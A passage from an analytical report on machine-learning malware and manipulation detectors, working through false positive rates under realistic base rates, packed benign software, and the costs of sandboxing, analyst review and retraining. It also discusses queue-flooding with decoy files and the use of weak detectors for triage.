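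The mix of malware and benign apps in the flagged 5% depends on the detector. Dense-layer analysis mostly flags malware, nearly all of which the classifier had already caught, so it adds only 1.15 percentage points to the plain network's false positive rate. ICNN flags benign apps about three times as often as malware and adds 7.5 points. On 100,000 benign apps, dense-layer analysis would raise 1,150 extra false alarms and ICNN would raise 7,500.

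Deferral doesn't help much with PAD-SMA, because most of its false positives are benign apps that the classifier itself labels malicious. The two adversarially trained networks without a detector have the same problem, with false positive rates of 6.45% and 9.61%.

The figures for deferred apps are consistent only if the study deferred every flagged app, including those the classifier had already labelled malicious. Under the combined decision rule, apps already labelled malicious would keep that label and need no further work. Dense-layer analysis would then defer only about 1% of apps, assuming its classifier makes the same mistakes as the plain network.

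### When manipulated files are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the proportion of files that are manipulated. In HagDe's tests, half the files were manipulated, and precision and recall both averaged 93.1% over the 15 attack patterns. We can use these figures to work out the effect of a more realistic mix.

1. Take 1,000 manipulated and 1,000 normal apps. With a recall of 93.1%, the detector flags 931 of the manipulated ones.
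2. With a precision of 93.1%, those 931 are 93.1% of all flags. There are 1,000 flags in total, so 69 of them fall on normal apps. The false alarm rate is 69 / 1,000, or 6.9%.
3. Now take 10,000 apps of which 1 in 100 is manipulated. The detector flags about 93 of the 100 manipulated apps.
4. It also flags 6.9% of the 9,900 normal apps, which is about 683.
5. The share of correct flags is 93 / (93 + 683), or about 12%.

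The detector is exactly as good as before, but seven out of eight flags are now wrong. If 1 app in 1,000 were manipulated, only about 1.3% of flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at 1 in 100, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%. (HagDe's average accuracy of 92.9% implies a slightly higher false alarm rate of 7.3%, which lowers the 12% to 11%.)

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an F1 score of about 0.9 on balanced data does not solve the problem of false positives on unbalanced data. They write that only a more accurate detector would, and they hope to build one by combining HagDe with other methods.

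### Packed and protected software

Some kinds of benign software are more likely than others to cause false alarms. HagDe wrongly flagged some apps with large amounts of encrypted code, which developers use to protect data or intellectual property. It also wrongly flagged an app that moved files around the disk, including programs that could run sensitive operations. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking an app's permissions against its purpose, since a game has less reason to read someone's contacts than an antivirus app has.

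The best measurements of this effect are for Windows malware classifiers, not manipulation detectors. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files from a security vendor's customers and found packing in 75% of the malware and, in the worst quarter, 50% of the benign files. At those rates, if 1 file in 100 is malicious, only about 1.5% of packed files are malware.

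They also packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, a commercial packer that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten scanners flagged 564 of them as malicious. Six of the scanners use machine learning on static features, and at least five of these six flagged 553 of the programs.

Training on more packed benign files helped, but only for packers the classifier had seen. When Aghakhani and colleagues left a packer out of the training data, the false positive rate on files packed with it was 43.65% for tElock, 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy. Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024) likewise found that classifiers can learn to treat particular packing routines as a sign of malware or of benign software, in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*.

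Even a classifier trained only on packed files can learn the wrong thing. One experiment in *Beyond the Wrapper*, a 2026 study of static classifiers, used only packed files, both benign and malicious. The classifier separated them largely by traces of certificates, which the malware lacked. Such a classifier might mistake a small developer's packed program for malware because it is unsigned.

A manipulation detector is probably at least as sensitive to packing as a malware classifier, because packing changes a file's byte counts, strings and sections, as an attacker's padding does. A vendor can avoid flagging well-known programs by keeping a list of exact copies, as OBELISK does for Windows system files, but this doesn't help a developer who has just released a new version.

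### After the flag

Blocking a flagged file takes none of the defender's time or computing power, but a false alarm stops users' programs from working and leaves developers to persuade a vendor that their software is harmless. If 12% of a detector's flags are correct, blocking is hard to justify except on the most sensitive computers.

A sandbox run is often the better option for packed software, because a packed program has to unpack itself to run. But according to *Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (2021), running files for dynamic analysis takes too many resources for most detection engines, so companies mostly keep it for writing signatures and for their analysis teams.

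A detector could reduce the number of files that need to run in a sandbox. Aghakhani and colleagues give VirusTotal's volume as over 680,000 new samples a day, and OBELISK's emulator took about 8 seconds per file. At that rate, running every sample would take roughly 63 machines working around the clock, while running only a flagged 5% would take about three. However, malware that the detector fails to flag would never reach the sandbox.

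An analyst can give the most reliable verdict but is much slower. *MOTIF* (2021), a collection of malware with carefully checked family labels, cites an average of ten hours to analyse a previously unseen sample fully. At that rate, the 776 flags in the HagDe example would take 7,760 hours, or about 83 hours for each manipulated app found. This is an upper limit, because most flags need less than a full analysis. Yang and colleagues allow their defender 500 files a month, which would occupy about 30 full-time analysts at ten hours per file.

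Research on human review often simulates the reviewers. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) reports that a system handling over a million samples detected more malware with fewer false positives than commercial antivirus products once it could consult an expert, but the expert was simulated. Real analysts get tired of false alarms and may start to dismiss genuine alerts.

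Language models may take over part of this work. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that analyzes a program with reverse-engineering tools and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files awaiting expert review because its other automated systems could not classify them. About 89% of the files the prototype called malicious were in fact malware. It found only 26% of the malware, with a false positive rate of 4%.

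Together, these three figures imply that a little over half the files in the queue were malicious, so about half of the files that the prototype did not label malicious must also have been malware. A defender could reasonably block the files such a tool labels malicious, but shouldn't release the rest on the basis of its output. The high precision also depends on the share of malware in the queue. If only 1 file in 100 were malicious, the same error rates would mean that about 6% of the files labeled malicious were actually malware.

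The last option is to collect flagged files for retraining, but this does not deal with the current file. Yang and colleagues assume that a vendor needs about a month to retrain. Retraining can reduce false alarms, as Smutz and Stavrou found when they added a few hundred doubtful documents to PDFrate's training data.

However, the labels have to be right. Many researchers take them from VirusTotal scanners, and Aghakhani and colleagues warn that packed benign programs then end up labeled as malware in the training data. A model trained on such data would be even more likely to flag packed software. Yang and colleagues note that anyone can upload files to the shared platforms from which vendors collect samples, and that vendors receive too many files to examine each one closely.

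### Flooding the queue

Every option that involves waiting has limited capacity, which an attacker can use up. An attacker could submit 5,000 harmless files, made to look as strange as possible, and fill all 500 places in the monthly inspection that Yang and colleagues describe. Malware that is only moderately unusual would then rank below the decoys and would not be inspected. The decoys don't have to evade anything, so they are much easier to produce than adversarial malware. Nobody has published an experiment testing this attack on a malware drift detector, so it is uncertain how well it would work.

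A defender could still keep this malware out by holding back every flagged file that doesn't fit in the queue, but honest developers would then have to wait until the flood ends. Conservative mode has no queue to flood, which is one of the few arguments for it when false alarms are frequent.

Grouping similar files makes it harder to flood analysts with decoys. *DEFEAT* (2026), a system for detecting ransomware from the way programs read and write files, sorts 20,944 suspicious records of file activity into 256 groups. An analyst who checks five from each group looks at 1,280 records, 94% fewer. Thousands of near-identical decoys would fall into a few groups and add few records to check. But an attacker can vary the decoys, or try to get one malicious file into a large group of harmless ones, where five random checks would probably miss it. Limiting how many files each account can submit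 would also help, at least against attackers who don't open many accounts.

### Where a weak detector still pays

A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still help analysts decide which files to examine first. HagDe flags manipulated apps about 13 times as often as normal ones (93.1% against 6.9%). In the example with 100 manipulated apps among 10,000, analysts with time for 100 apps would find about one manipulated app by picking at random and about 12 by picking from the flagged apps. An adaptive attacker can reverse this benefit by altering a file to get a low score, which moves it to the back of the queue. Analysts should therefore keep some of their time for files chosen at random.

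The number of flags can also reveal a campaign when no single flag is convincing. If a defender scans 10,000 apps a day and none are manipulated, HagDe's false alarm rate would produce about 690 flags, and chance alone would usually move that by about 25 in either direction. With 100 manipulated apps, the expected number is 776, an increase of more than three times the usual variation. Twenty manipulated apps would add only about 17 flags, too few to notice in one day. Real traffic also varies more than this calculation assumes, since a popular new packer or programming framework could raise the count just as much. An increase is therefore a reason to investigate the flagged files, and grouping them by similarity would soon show whether they share a source.

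The remaining benefit is that attackers who haven't adapted to the detector must do more work or fail. PAD-SMA stopped nearly all the malware from the oblivious attack, and an attacker who runs a public tool unchanged is in much the same position. Whether this is worth the false alarms depends on how much malware is manipulated. Zhang and colleagues added HagDe to a version of MaMaDroid and varied the share of manipulated samples. With none, the combination detected malware slightly worse than MaMaDroid alone. At 10%, HagDe improved the F1 score by 0.79%, and at 90% by 474.4%, mostly because MaMaDroid alone had almost stopped working.
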